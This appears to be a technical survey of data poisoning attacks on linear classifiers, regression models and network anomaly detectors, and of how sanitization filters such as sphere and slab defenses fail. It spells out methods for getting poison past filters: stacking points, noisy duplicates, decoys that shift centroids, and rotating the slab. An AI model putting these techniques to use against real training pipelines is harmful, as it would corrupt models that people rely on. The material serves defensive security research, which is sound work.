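| Dataset | ε | Clean error, no filter | Clean error, both filters | Poisoned error, no filter | Poisoned error, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.10 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 3.4% |
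| Dogfish | 0.03 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Enron | 0.03 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 34.8% | 28.8% |

On MNIST-1-7, the filters help much more against a large attack budget than a small one. At ε = 0.03, the best attack without a filter reaches an error of 3.6%. With the filters, the error is 2.4% even without poison, so they can lower it by at most about one percentage point. At ε = 0.10, they reduce the poisoned error from 8.9% to 3.4%. A defender could reasonably leave this dataset unfiltered only if they expect little poison.

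The rule on pixel values also provides some of the protection on MNIST-1-7, since attacks become much stronger when pixels can go up to 10. But when Steinhardt and colleagues left that rule out, the error still stayed at or below 4% with three times as much poison, so the filters contributed substantially to that result.

On Dogfish, the filters prevent about half of the rise in error. The remaining error of 5.5%, measured by Suya and colleagues, is higher than the 4% that Steinhardt and colleagues reported at ten times the budget. Suya and colleagues used stronger attacks and let the attacker see the test images, which matters a lot on this dataset. Different cut-offs may also have contributed. The 5.5% is still below the certified 10%, but the comparison shows that other attacks can cause more error than the worst of a few tested ones.

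The filters help least on Enron, where they prevent only a fifth of the rise in error. They shrink the attacker's region enough to give Enron a higher ratio of separation to region width than Dogfish has without filters. Yet poisoning raises the error by 25.6 points on filtered Enron and by about 8 on unfiltered Dogfish. The likely reason is Enron's ratio of separation to spread, which is 1.18 with or without the filters. Many legitimate emails and spam messages lie close to the boundary, so even a small shift in the boundary misclassifies many of them.

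Known attacks can also make an unfiltered dataset look safer than it is. On Enron, several of the attacks that Suya and colleagues tested did less damage when they used more poison. The best possible attack would never do that, so stronger attacks must exist. They also calculated an approximate upper limit on the error for two unfiltered datasets at ε = 0.03. The limit was 20.1% for MNIST-1-7, where the strongest attack they tested reached 3.6%, and 34.9% for Dogfish, where the strongest reached 8.7%.

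When the defender knows the true centroids and uses both filters, the corresponding limits are 7% and 10%, even at ε = 0.3. The two calculations differ in their input rules and in how they penalise large weights, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest the filters make a big difference to what a defender can guarantee, including on MNIST-1-7, where they make little difference against small amounts of poison from the known attacks.

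### Counting the labels that would have to change

In November 2025, Gupta and colleagues proposed a different way to measure a dataset's robustness. They chose one test point and asked how many training labels an attacker would have to change before some linear classifier could fit all the changed labels and give that point the attacker's chosen label. Changing two training labels was enough to get one handwritten 0 classified as a 4.

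Their attacker can only change labels and wants one particular mistake, such as the approval of a loan, so it has less power and a narrower goal than the attacker in the 2017 experiments. It also knows less, because it knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier, not the training method or the loss.

Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether the number of changes is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore calculated lower and upper limits. For the lower limit, they split the training set into small parts and added up the exact answers for each part. For the upper limit, they added many copies of the test point with the attacker's label to the training set and trained a classifier on the result. If that classifier gives the test point the attacker's label, the number of original training points it misclassifies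 is enough changes to satisfy the definition.

The table gives average results for four of the 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier trained on the changed labels gave the test point the label the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Training points | Lower limit | Upper limit | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 33% |
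| Clothing, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 (12.9%) | 98% |
| SST sentiment data, word features | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 (25.4%) | 99% |

The limits are far apart, so the true numbers are uncertain. The success rate on the digits is low for a different reason: the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and ordinary training may choose another that fits the changed labels just as well.

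By this measure, the digits look fragile and the sentiment data look robust, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the poisoning experiments. This is partly because the classifier must fit every label after the changes. If the classes overlap so much that every linear classifier misclassifies at least 20% of the clean training points, the measure is at least 20% for any test point, even one that already has the label the attacker wants. Overlap therefore makes a dataset look more robust by this measure, whereas in Suya and colleagues' analysis it makes the dataset easier to poison.

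The measure also can't show how well the sphere and slab filters would work, because Gupta and colleagues' victim trains on all the data. The sphere would probably do little against this attacker, because distance alone barely separates mislabeled from correctly labeled points when there are many features.

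## Attacks of 3% or less designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues tested the filters under more realistic conditions in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, first posted in 2018. The defender fits the filters to the poisoned data and removes 5% of each class before training a support vector machine. With at most 3% poison, their attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Steinhardt and colleagues' attack had reached 23% on IMDB.

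They ran five filters, one at a time. Three of them use no centroids:

- The loss filter trains a classifier on all the received data and removes the points with the highest loss under it.
- The singular-value filter finds a set of directions that captures at least 95% of the variation in the data, and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

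The attacker does not know which filter the defender will choose, so the same poison has to get past all five. Koh and colleagues judged each attack by its result against whichever filter defended best. They designed the poison to satisfy both the sphere and slab limits, so running the two filters together would probably have removed little more of it.

### Why the filters let the poison through

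The sphere and slab filters depend on the data only through the class averages and the cut-offs, and 3% poison barely moves the averages. An attacker can therefore predict roughly which points the filters will keep, then solve an optimisation problem to find which of those points raise the test loss most.

The other three filters are more sensitive to small groups of points, and an attacker can exploit this by stacking the poison in a few places. A point far from all the clean data passes the nearest-neighbour filter if it has several copies beside it. A large enough stack can make the singular-value filter treat the stack's direction as normal. Training reduces the total loss more by fitting forty points in one spot than by fitting a single stray point, and the loss filter gives low scores to points that are fitted well.

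Adding a little random noise to the copies defeats duplicate removal, because the copies become distinct but stay close together. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors are suited to errors that arise independently, such as faulty measurements. An attacker can coordinate the poisoned points so that each one makes the others look normal.

### Two locations are enough

Convexity lets an attacker merge poisoned points without weakening the attack on a given classifier. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class support vector machine, merging them need not change the classifier that training produces either. Their result assumes that the feasible set is fixed and is convex for each label. If poisoned points in that set make training produce a classifier θ̂, the attacker can get exactly the same θ̂ from poison at only two locations, one for each label, without using more points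 in total.

The proof looks at how the points pull on the weights. With a penalty on large weights, only one θ gives the lowest total loss, and at that θ the pulls balance:

λθ̂ = (sum of yx over the clean points that pull) + (sum of yx over the poisoned points that pull).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. A point pulls at full strength if y⟨θ̂, x⟩ is below 1 and not at all if it is above 1. At exactly 1, its pull can be anywhere from zero to full strength. The poison enters the equation only through its total pull, so any other poison with the same total produces the same θ̂.

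The poisoned points labelled +1 that pull at full strength have a total pull equal to their number times their average position. This average is also in the feasible set, because the set is convex. Each of the points has ⟨θ̂, x⟩ of at most 1, so their average does too, and a point placed there can pull at full strength. The attacker can therefore move all of them to the average position without changing θ̂. For example, if an attack uses ten points at (0.5, 2.5) and thirty at (0.5, 0.5), all labelled +1 and all with a loss above zero, their total pull is (20, 40), the same as that of forty points at (0.5, 1).

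The same step works for points labeled −1, and the attacker can drop any poisoned points that don't pull. A point that pulls at only part of its full strength counts as a fraction of a point, so the theorem may require a fractional number of copies.

The result also holds for logistic regression, where the proof uses a weighted average because points with a higher loss have more influence on the model. For a support vector machine with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct points are enough, or 90 for the ten digits.

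A filter that catches scattered poison but misses tight clusters therefore does not reduce the worst case. The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set, but all five filters change with the data they receive. Koh and colleagues argue that this change usually helps the attacker, because stacking the poison tends to make it look more normal.

### The damage from three attacks

Koh and colleagues built three attacks on these ideas. The influence attack repeatedly moves the two poisoned points in the direction that most raises the test loss, as Biggio and colleagues did with their single image, and returns them to the feasible set after each step. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts with a bad classifier that training could plausibly produce and looks for feasible points that would lead training toward it. The min-max attack adapts the algorithm Steinhardt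 and colleagues used to calculate their bound, adding the condition that a chosen bad classifier must fit the poisoned points well, because points that training never fits may do little harm.

The table shows the test error with 3% poison under the most effective filter. The separate figures for IMDB come from the 2018 preprint.

| Dataset | Clean error | Influence | KKT | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
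| Enron | 2.9% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 11.9% | too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | about 8% | – | – |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged | – | – |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | – | – | 13.7% |

On Enron, 124 poisoned emails caused about 215 more mistakes on a test set of 1,035, raising the test error by nearly 21 percentage points. Koh and colleagues point out that so few points can cause so many mistakes largely because of the hinge loss. If training minimised the number of mistakes instead, each poisoned point could outweigh only one mistake on a clean point, so 3% poison could raise the error on the clean training data by at most 3 percentage points.

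Smaller budgets also worked. In the preprint, the influence attack with 1% poison raised the error to 13% on Enron and 5% on Dogfish.

The 8% on Dogfish is twice what Steinhardt and colleagues' attacks achieved with ten times the budget. Here the attacker knew the test images, as in Suya and colleagues' tests, and could influence the centroids. The defender ran only one filter at a time. These differences probably explain most of the gap.

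The attacks again had little effect on MNIST-1-7, but handwritten digits are not resistant in general. With all ten digits, the attacks doubled the error to 15.2% against the sphere filter and raised it to 13.7% against the loss filter. The slab filter is defined for two classes, so it does not directly apply to ten.

A defender also can't rely on the attacks requiring a lot of computation. The KKT attack reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds on two processor cores. The influence attack took 286 minutes to reach the same error, even with a graphics card.

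The filters did limit attacks that were not designed to evade them. A label-flipping attack raised the error on Enron by only 2 percentage points against the sphere filter. An older version of the influence attack kept its points within the sphere and slab limits but did not stack them. It reached at most 11% error because the loss and singular-value filters removed many of the points. Steinhardt and colleagues' attack, even with better handling of whole-number word counts, reached only 10% error against the loss filter.

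Requiring word counts to be whole numbers did little to protect the text data. Koh and colleagues limited the poison's expected squared distance from the centroid after rounding, instead of designing the poison for a smaller sphere. This limit includes the distance that rounding is expected to add to fractional counts, so the optimisation produces mostly whole numbers and leaves little to round. The change added a few percentage points to the error on Enron.

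### What each filter contributed

The preprint also examines how much each filter limited the influence attack and finds that the sphere filter was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change the classifier almost at will.

The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, which was a large share of the damage on the image data. With 1% poison and no slab filter, the attack raised the error to 4% on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish. With the slab filter, the attack hardly changed the error on MNIST-1-7, and the error on Dogfish stayed at 5%. On Enron, the attack added 15 points or more, so a reduction of a few points made little difference. These results fit the geometry, since the slab protects best when the classes are far apart.

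The loss filter also reduced the error on Enron by a few points, partly because of rounding. A planned word count of 0.01 is occasionally rounded to 1, and if the classifier gives that word a large weight, the poisoned email has a high loss. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters did almost nothing to reduce the error.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated outlier detector would solve the problem. As the example of the high-dimensional Gaussian class showed, even a detector with a perfect model of the clean data may have to accept points that together shift the data's averages a long way.

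### Stronger regularization can increase the damage

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization, here a larger penalty on large weights, can raise test error under poisoning, even though it limits how much any one point can change the classifier. They prepared their attacks on Enron for a penalty of λ = 0.09, then varied the defender's penalty from 0.009 to 0.9. Against the sphere filter, test error generally rose as the penalty grew. The sphere's scores don't depend on the classifier, so the filter removed the same points each time, and the penalty changed only how training responded to the remaining poison.

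Their explanation is that a heavily penalised classifier has more trouble fitting both the clean data and the poison. A clean point that the classifier gets right by a wide margin has no loss, so it does not pull on the weights. If poison moves the boundary toward it, the point starts to pull back. But a strong penalty keeps the weights small, so many clean points already have a loss above zero and pull at full strength, and they cannot pull any harder when poison is added.

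Weakening the regularization penalty is not a dependable defense. At λ = 0.009, error from the influence attack fell below 10% against the sphere filter, but the min-max attack still caused 22% error. A stronger penalty can also help the loss filter by changing the classifier in a way that raises the loss on some poison that would otherwise pass.

Demontis and colleagues found the opposite in a 2019 study of image recognition, where attacks did more damage when the penalty was weaker. Koh and colleagues point out that the study used no filters and had few training points relative to the number of features (500 images of digits, for example). In those conditions a classifier overfits easily, and a stronger penalty may well help. The Enron attacks do not seem to rely on overfitting, because if they did, a stronger penalty would have weakened them.

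### How much the attacker needs to know

The attacker in the main experiments knows the clean training data, the test set, the training method and the strength of the penalty. To see how much knowing the test set mattered, Koh and colleagues designed the Enron attacks using only the training data.

| Attack | Error on Enron, test set known | Error on Enron, test set unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
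| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The influence attack loses almost half its effect because it tunes the poison to the particular test emails. The min-max attack still raises the error more than sixfold, so knowledge of the test set explains only a modest part of the result.

An attacker's mistakes about the training method matter mainly when the defender uses the loss filter. Koh and colleagues tested attacks against a defender who trained with logistic loss instead of hinge loss, and against another who stopped after a single pass through the data. The attacks stayed effective against the other four filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. Keeping the training method secret might therefore help a defender who uses this filter. An attacker can respond by choosing poisoned points with lower loss, which leaves a wider margin for error.

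The experiments cover only automatic filters. A poisoned email is a list of word counts that may not match any grammatical message, and the attacker also chooses its label. A person reading the training data might notice ungrammatical text or a wrong label, though few organisations could check every message.

All the tests removed 5% of each class, so they don't show how well these attacks would work against the stricter 30% cut-off. An attacker could also exceed the 24% reached on Enron. Koh and colleagues did not try to make the filters discard especially useful clean points, and Suya and colleagues later reached 28.8% with both the sphere and slab filters in place.

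### Later studies of regression

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) considered the sphere and slab filters for regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. They tested neither filter and rejected both as not viable because Steinhardt and colleagues had already shown them failing on IMDB. This reasoning overlooks the image datasets on which the filters worked. A better reason might have been that ordinary regression data have no classes, and so no class centroids to measure from.

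The study is more useful as evidence that small amounts of poison are a realistic threat. Its main example is a dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner for which too high a dose risks bleeding and too low a dose risks clotting. The dataset's 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. Müller and colleagues added 2% poison, about one contributor's share. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a smaller substitute dataset. Across seven kinds of model, the median error still rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the share of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by 21%.

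The error of one model, Huber regression, barely changed, going from 8.40 to 8.46. Huber regression limits the influence of points with large errors. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested it against attacks designed to be hard to detect. The attacker had two goals, to increase the model's error and to keep the poison close to what the clean data would predict, and they varied the weight on each. Huber regression did poorly on data about loans, heart disease and house prices, but not on data about the energy use of appliances.

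The stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model. But when the attacker put most of the weight on stealth, most of the defenses left the error higher than with no defense. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model to the points with the smallest errors and discards the rest. In a simple example, it discarded several clean points and none of the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that once there is enough poison, the model shifts so far toward it that clean points have the larger errors.

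They did not test the sphere or slab filters, and many of their attacks used far more than 3% poison, so the results can't be applied directly to Koh and colleagues' setting. They do show that poison can look ordinary to a filter in models other than classifiers, and even when the attacker doesn't know which defense is in use.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also proposed a defense, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is and removes points that fall outside a band around the prediction. The defender does not have to guess how much poison there is, and the band widens when the poison conflicts with the clean data. BayesClean did better than most of the other defenses once poison exceeded about 20–30% of the data. However, the attacker in these experiments did not know which defense was in use, so they did not test BayesClean against poison designed to stay inside its band.

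## What happens when the centroids are computed from poisoned data

A defender who doesn't know the true centroids can use empirical centroids, which average all the points received in each class, including the poisoned ones. The poisoned points can then shift the filter meant to remove them. With 3% poison, this shift is often too small to matter, but with 30% it can undo most of the protection that the filters gave the image datasets.

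### How far a centroid can move

Suppose the attacker puts all the poison in one class, at a single point x, and it makes up a share α of that class. If the clean points in the class average μ, the empirical centroid is

μ̂ = (1 − α)μ + αx.

Subtracting this from x gives

x − μ̂ = (1 − α)(x − μ).

The filter measures distance from μ̂, so the poison looks closer to the centre of its class than it is. With a fixed cut-off r, the sphere filter keeps the poison if (1 − α)‖x − μ‖ is at most r.

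Let p be the class's share of the clean data. The class then has pn clean points and εn poisoned ones, which makes α equal to ε/(p + ε) and 1/(1 − α) equal to 1 + ε/p. Poison that passes the sphere filter can therefore

- lie up to r(1 + ε/p) from the true centroid, and
- move the centroid by up to r × ε/p.

The centroid of a smaller class is easier to move. On Enron, where 30% of the clean emails are spam, an attacker with ε = 0.03 can move the spam centroid by 10% of its radius but the centroid of legitimate mail by only about 4%.

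In the two-dimensional example, the true centroids are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with r = 3 and s = 6. If the classes are balanced and ε = 0.3, the poison can lie up to 4.8 from its true class centroid, instead of 3, and still pass the sphere filter. An attacker can put all the poison at (2, 4.8) with label +1, which moves the positive centroid to (2, 1.8). The poison is then exactly 3 from the poisoned centroid and passes, although it would have failed easily with the true centroids. With ε = 0.03, the attacker can move the centroid by at most 0.18.

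### Turning the slab

The slab filter measures along the line joining the centroids, so moving one centroid changes the direction of measurement. In the example with poison at (2, 4.8), the poison changes the vector between the centroids from (4, 0) to (4, 1.8), turning it by about 24°. The poison's offset from its centroid is (0, 3), so its slab score is 3 × 1.8 = 5.4. This is below the cut-off of 6, and the poison passes both filters.

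An attacker can turn the slab a little further. If the sphere allows the centroid to move less than the gap between the centroids, the largest possible turn is given by

sin(turn) = (ε/p) × r / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

When the poison turns the line between the centroids as far as it can, the centroid moves at right angles to the new line. The poison lies in that same direction from the centroid, so its slab score is zero and the slab filter does not remove it.

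Poison can also widen the slab by pulling the centroids together. The slab score is a distance multiplied by the gap between the centroids, so a fixed cut-off allows a larger distance when the gap is smaller. With ε = 0.3, the attacker can put all the poison at (−2.56, 1.5) with label +1. The positive centroid moves to (0.29, 0.56), the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.36, and the slab's allowed distance on either side of the centroid grows from 1.5 to 2.54. The poison just passes both filters, even though it is beyond the centre of the negative class. The sensible classifier θ = (2, 0) has a loss of 6.1 on this poison, whereas it had no loss on any point that survived the filters with true centroids.

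The table gives the limits when all the poison is at one point and the classes are balanced. The last column is the lowest first coordinate that poison labelled +1 can have. The 784-feature version is the earlier one with 782 useless features and a radius of 29.

| Centroids | Features | ε | Largest centroid movement | Largest turn | Lowest first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 or 784 | any | 0 | 0° | 0.5 |
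| Empirical | 2 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 2.6° | 0.27 |
| Empirical | 2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 26.7° | −2.56 |
| Empirical | 784 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 25.8° | −13.0 |

With two features, the poison can't reach the midpoint between the classes until ε is about 0.06. With 784 features, 3% poison can go far past the negative centroid, because the radius is more than seven times the gap. At about 7% poison, the attacker can make the two centroids coincide. Every slab score is then zero, so the slab filter keeps everything.

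When the centroids are computed from poisoned data, the useless features weaken the slab, which they did not do when the defender knew the true centroids. They force the defender to use a large radius, which lets the attacker move the centroid a long way. The effect of a given amount of poison therefore depends on the ratio of the radius to the gap, which can differ a lot between datasets.

### Cut-offs that move with the data

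These limits assume fixed cut-offs. A defender who computes the centroids from the received data will usually also set the cut-offs as percentiles of that data's scores. If the poison makes up a larger share of its class than the filter removes, it can determine the cut-off, and then nothing limits how far it moves the centroid.

With less poison, the clean points set the cut-off, but the poison can still raise it. Take a Gaussian class with many features, where clean points are about √d from the true centroid, and put the poison at distance L. The centroid moves by αL. Most clean points lie nearly at right angles to that movement, so their distance from the centroid grows to about √(d + α²L²). The poison's own distance is (1 − α)L. It scores no higher than the clean points if

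L ≤ √d / √(1 − 2α).

With a fixed cut-off of √d, the limit would be √d/(1 − α). The two limits are almost the same for small amounts of poison. At α = 5%, both let the poison go about 5% farther than √d. At α = 25%, the percentile cut-off allows 41% farther and the fixed one 33%. As α approaches one half, the percentile cut-off's limit grows without bound.

An attacker can do much more with decoys, which are points that the filter removes but that have already moved the centroid. Suppose someone sends the Enron spam filter a message, labelled spam, that consists of one word repeated a million times. There are about 1,241 clean spam messages, so this message moves the spam centroid by about 805 units. Ordinary spam is now about that far from the centroid, so the 95th-percentile cut-off also rises to about 805. The filter removes the decoy, but other poison can now lie anywhere within about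 805 units of the displaced centroid. The slab fails too, because the line between the two centroids now runs almost entirely in the direction of the repeated word's count.

With a fixed cut-off, the same decoy would make the filter remove nearly all genuine spam, which the defender would probably notice. Capping message length would prevent this trick, and the rule on pixel values restricts it for images. But the limits derived above apply only when all the poison passes the filter.

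### Masking

Outliers can go undetected because they distort the averages used to find them. Statisticians call this masking. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates it with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Suppose someone records the fourth as 63.1. A common test calculates how many standard deviations each value is from the mean and flags anything beyond 2.5. The wrong value raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. It is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so the test doesn't flag it.

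The test wouldn't flag a larger mistake either, because among n measurements no value can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For five measurements, that limit is 1.79. The test needs at least nine measurements before it can flag anything.

Poisoned points can weaken the sphere filter in two ways. They shift the centroid toward themselves, as a wrong value shifts a mean, and they can raise a percentile cut-off, as a wrong value raises a standard deviation. A fixed cut-off avoids the second problem but not the first.

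Rousseeuw and Hubert measure an estimate's resistance by its breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 1/n for the mean of n points, since replacing one point is enough, and about 50% for the median. When they replaced the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a median-based measure of spread, the wrong measurement's score rose from 1.79 to 1,277.5.

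Masking also occurs with several variables. In data on the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, three dinosaurs with heavy bodies and small brains stretch the usual ellipse around the data toward themselves, so they lie near its edge and don't stand out. They are obvious when a robust method fits the ellipse to the majority of the species.

Swamping is the opposite error, in which outliers make good points look bad. It also happens in the two-dimensional example. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the slab keeps about 87% of the clean positives when there is no poison. Poison at (2, 4.8) rotates the slab, which then keeps only about 72% of them and accepts all of the poison.

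### The image datasets with 30% poison

Steinhardt and colleagues measured how much centroid movement matters on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. They used both filters, as in their tests with true centroids, but computed the centroids from the clean and poisoned data together. At ε = 0.3 the results were very different.

| Dataset | Error with true centroids | Error with empirical centroids | Test hinge loss, clean | Test hinge loss, empirical centroids |
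|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | at most 4% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Dogfish | at most 4% | 22% | 0.05 | 0.59 |

An error of 40% on MNIST-1-7 means about 865 mistakes on the 2,163 test images, not far from what guessing would produce. On Dogfish, 22% means about 132 mistakes on 600 images.

The attack on MNIST-1-7 resembled the one in the two-dimensional example. Almost all the poison was at one location, which moved the centroid of its class and rotated the slab. The poison could then lie far beyond the opposite class's centroid, well outside the region that filters based on the true centroids would have allowed. The sphere filter alone did not stop the attack.

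MNIST-1-7 stayed safe with up to 650 poisoned images (ε = 0.05), with a training loss of at most 0.12. Steinhardt and colleagues describe the results on Dogfish as similar. Under the usual assumptions, a loss of 0.12 limits the test error to 12%. This guarantee is weaker than with true centroids, where the loss stayed below 0.1 with six times as much poison.

The 40% figure may overstate what an attacker could do with real images, because the calculation used only distances and angles between points and could not require every pixel value to be between 0 and 1. The calculation also kept the cut-offs fixed and considered only poison that passes the filters. This leaves out decoys, so the true worst case could be higher.

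### Reducing the search to seven vectors

When the feasible set is fixed, the worst poison for a given classifier θ is many copies of a single point. With empirical centroids this is no longer true, because each poisoned point affects whether the others pass the defense. The attacker has to choose the whole set together, which appears to require an intractable search over hundreds of points with hundreds of features each.

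Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the attacker needs at most four locations for the poison, one with a hinge loss above zero and one with zero loss for each label. The attack still works if two points with the same label and a loss above zero are merged at their midpoint, because their average stays the same and so the centroid and filters don't move. The same is true of two points with the same label and zero loss. Points with zero loss do no direct harm to θ, but they can help the attacker by moving a centroid.

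The problem then involves only seven vectors: the four poison locations, the averages of the two clean classes, and θ. If we assume for now that the share of the poison at each location is known, each empirical centroid is a fixed mixture of these vectors, and the sphere score, the slab score and the hinge loss depend only on inner products between them. These inner products form a symmetric 7 × 7 table with 28 distinct entries. Six are already known because they involve only θ and the clean averages, so 22 remain to be found.

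Every condition on the poison is linear in these entries. The table must also contain the inner products of real vectors, which it does if it has no negative eigenvalues and the data have enough features. Finding the best such table is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. The program's size does not depend on the number of features, so it is no larger for Dogfish, with 2,048 features, than for MNIST-1-7, with 784. It is then easy to construct poisoned points with the inner products it finds.

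The shares are not known in advance, though, and treating them as unknowns would make the conditions nonlinear. Steinhardt and colleagues instead picked the four shares at random many times, solved the program for each choice and kept the worst result. Only three shares can vary freely because the four add up to 1, so random sampling covers the possibilities reasonably well. But it can miss the true maximum, which would make the calculated upper limit slightly too low.

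The earlier guarantee that the attack and the upper limit are close together also no longer holds. It relied on combining the points from all rounds into one attack. With empirical centroids, two attacks can each pass the filters while their combination fails. In the two-dimensional example at ε = 0.3, putting all the poison at (2, 4.8) passes the filters, and by symmetry so does putting it all at (2, −4.8). If the attacker puts half at each location, their effects on the centroid cancel and it stays at (2, 0). Every poisoned point is then 4.8 from the centroid, and the sphere filter removes them all.

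Steinhardt and colleagues therefore kept the rounds separate. They drew εn poisoned points from each round's locations and shares, trained a classifier on each resulting attack, and reported the most damaging one. They found that this often gave good attacks and limits in practice, but there is no proof that it always does.

### Does the attacker need to follow the centroids?

Koh and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by recalculating the centroids while designing the poison, compared with treating them as fixed. On MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3, the attack that recalculated the centroids raised the test error by 7.5 percentage points, while the attack that treated them as fixed raised it by 1.1. At 3% poison, there was little difference between the two attacks.

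The formula for the sphere suggests that if an attacker splits 3% poison evenly between two balanced classes, each centroid can move by at most 3% of its sphere's radius. With 30% poison, it can move by up to 30%, and poison designed for the original centroids does not exploit most of that possible movement.

The rise of 7.5 points is much smaller than the increase to 40% that Steinhardt and colleagues found with the same amount of poison. The two studies used different attacks and set the cut-offs differently, and the 2017 attacker could use impossible pixel values. It isn't clear how much each difference contributed to the gap. Both results show that empirical centroids are a serious weakness on this dataset when there is a lot of poison.

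Shifts in the centroids probably explain little of the damage that Koh and colleagues' attacks did to the text datasets with 3% poison. Better centroids would therefore help a defender less against small amounts of poison in text than against large amounts in images.

### Moving a centroid one point at a time

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studied a simpler version of this problem in network security. The detector averages past traffic and raises an alarm at anything farther than r from that average. It is a sphere filter for a single class, except that it updates its centroid after each new point. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request that lies outside the sphere. The best strategy is to keep adding points on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of that request, so that the sphere moves toward it.

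If the detector keeps all its data, each new point affects the centroid less than the one before. If it starts with n clean points, i poisoned points can move the centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Many detectors discard old data to keep up with changes in normal traffic, which makes them easier to attack. If the detector always averages over n points, the centroid can move by i/n radii.

| Distance to move, in radii | Poisoned points needed if all data are kept | Poisoned points needed if the detector averages over n points |
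|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65n | 0.5n |
| 1 | 1.7n | n |
| 3 | 19n | 3n |

The second column of results applies when each new point replaces the detector's current average. It also holds on average when each new point replaces a random old point. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the old point most similar to the new one, hoping to preserve the variety of the data. The attack still progressed at a steady rate, and it was even faster with many features.

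An attacker can move the centroid farther when the defender filters the whole dataset at once than when the defender screens each point on arrival and keeps all the data. Filtering at once lets the centroid move by up to ε/p radii, which is 0.6 for balanced classes with ε = 0.3. Screening on arrival limits the shift to ln(1.6), or 0.47 radii, if the poison all arrives after the clean data. The shift is smaller because early poison has to pass a filter that has barely moved, whereas a filter applied at the end tests every point against the final centroid.

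These results let the attacker send all the new traffic. If the attacker sends only a share ν of it, clean points keep pulling the centroid back, and the pull gets stronger the farther the centroid has moved. The two forces balance at

ν/(1 − ν) radii,

and on average the centroid never goes beyond that, however long the attack lasts. If ν is the poison's share of a class, this equals ε/p, the same limit as for a filter applied once.

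Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. To get the detector to accept these attacks, an attacker would have to move the centroid by 0.058 to 0.179 radii, which requires controlling 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. For the exploit that needed 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the theory was accurate in this case. We can't infer much from these percentages about poisoning a classifier, because the malicious requests were already just outside the sphere and the attacker only needed the detector to accept one of them.

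The limit also assumes that the detector accepts all the clean traffic. As the sphere moves, it starts to reject some of that traffic, which weakens the pull back toward the true centroid. Kloft and Laskov proposed watching the false alarm rate and, if it gets too high, returning to an earlier safe state and pausing the updates. With a low enough alarm threshold, the limit on the centroid's movement stays close to ν/(1 − ν). The removal rate of a sphere or slab filter with percentile cut-offs can't provide this kind of warning, because the filter removes the same share of the data however far the centroids move.

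*Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, connects gradual attacks of this kind to masking. In its example, an attacker feeds a detector values that are each within the accepted range until the threshold has shifted enough to hide the real attack. Masking is still a research problem for detectors that process data as it arrives. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) addresses it by replacing the mean with a running estimate of the geometric median.

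### Turning a network detector

The closest earlier parallel to turning the slab is an attack on a detector for large computer networks. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which traffic varies most. Normal traffic stays close to these directions, and the detector raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) considers an attacker who plans to flood part of the network the following week. During the training week, the attacker adds irregular bursts of useless traffic along the same route. High variance on this route then becomes part of the detector's model of normal traffic, and its directions turn toward the planned attack.

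On data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites, the detector missed 4% of attacks when it was trained on clean data. Adding an average of 10% more traffic to the links along the route raised the miss rate to 24%. A slower version of the attack increased the traffic by 5% each week, and after three weeks an attack had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Letting the detector use more directions didn't help.

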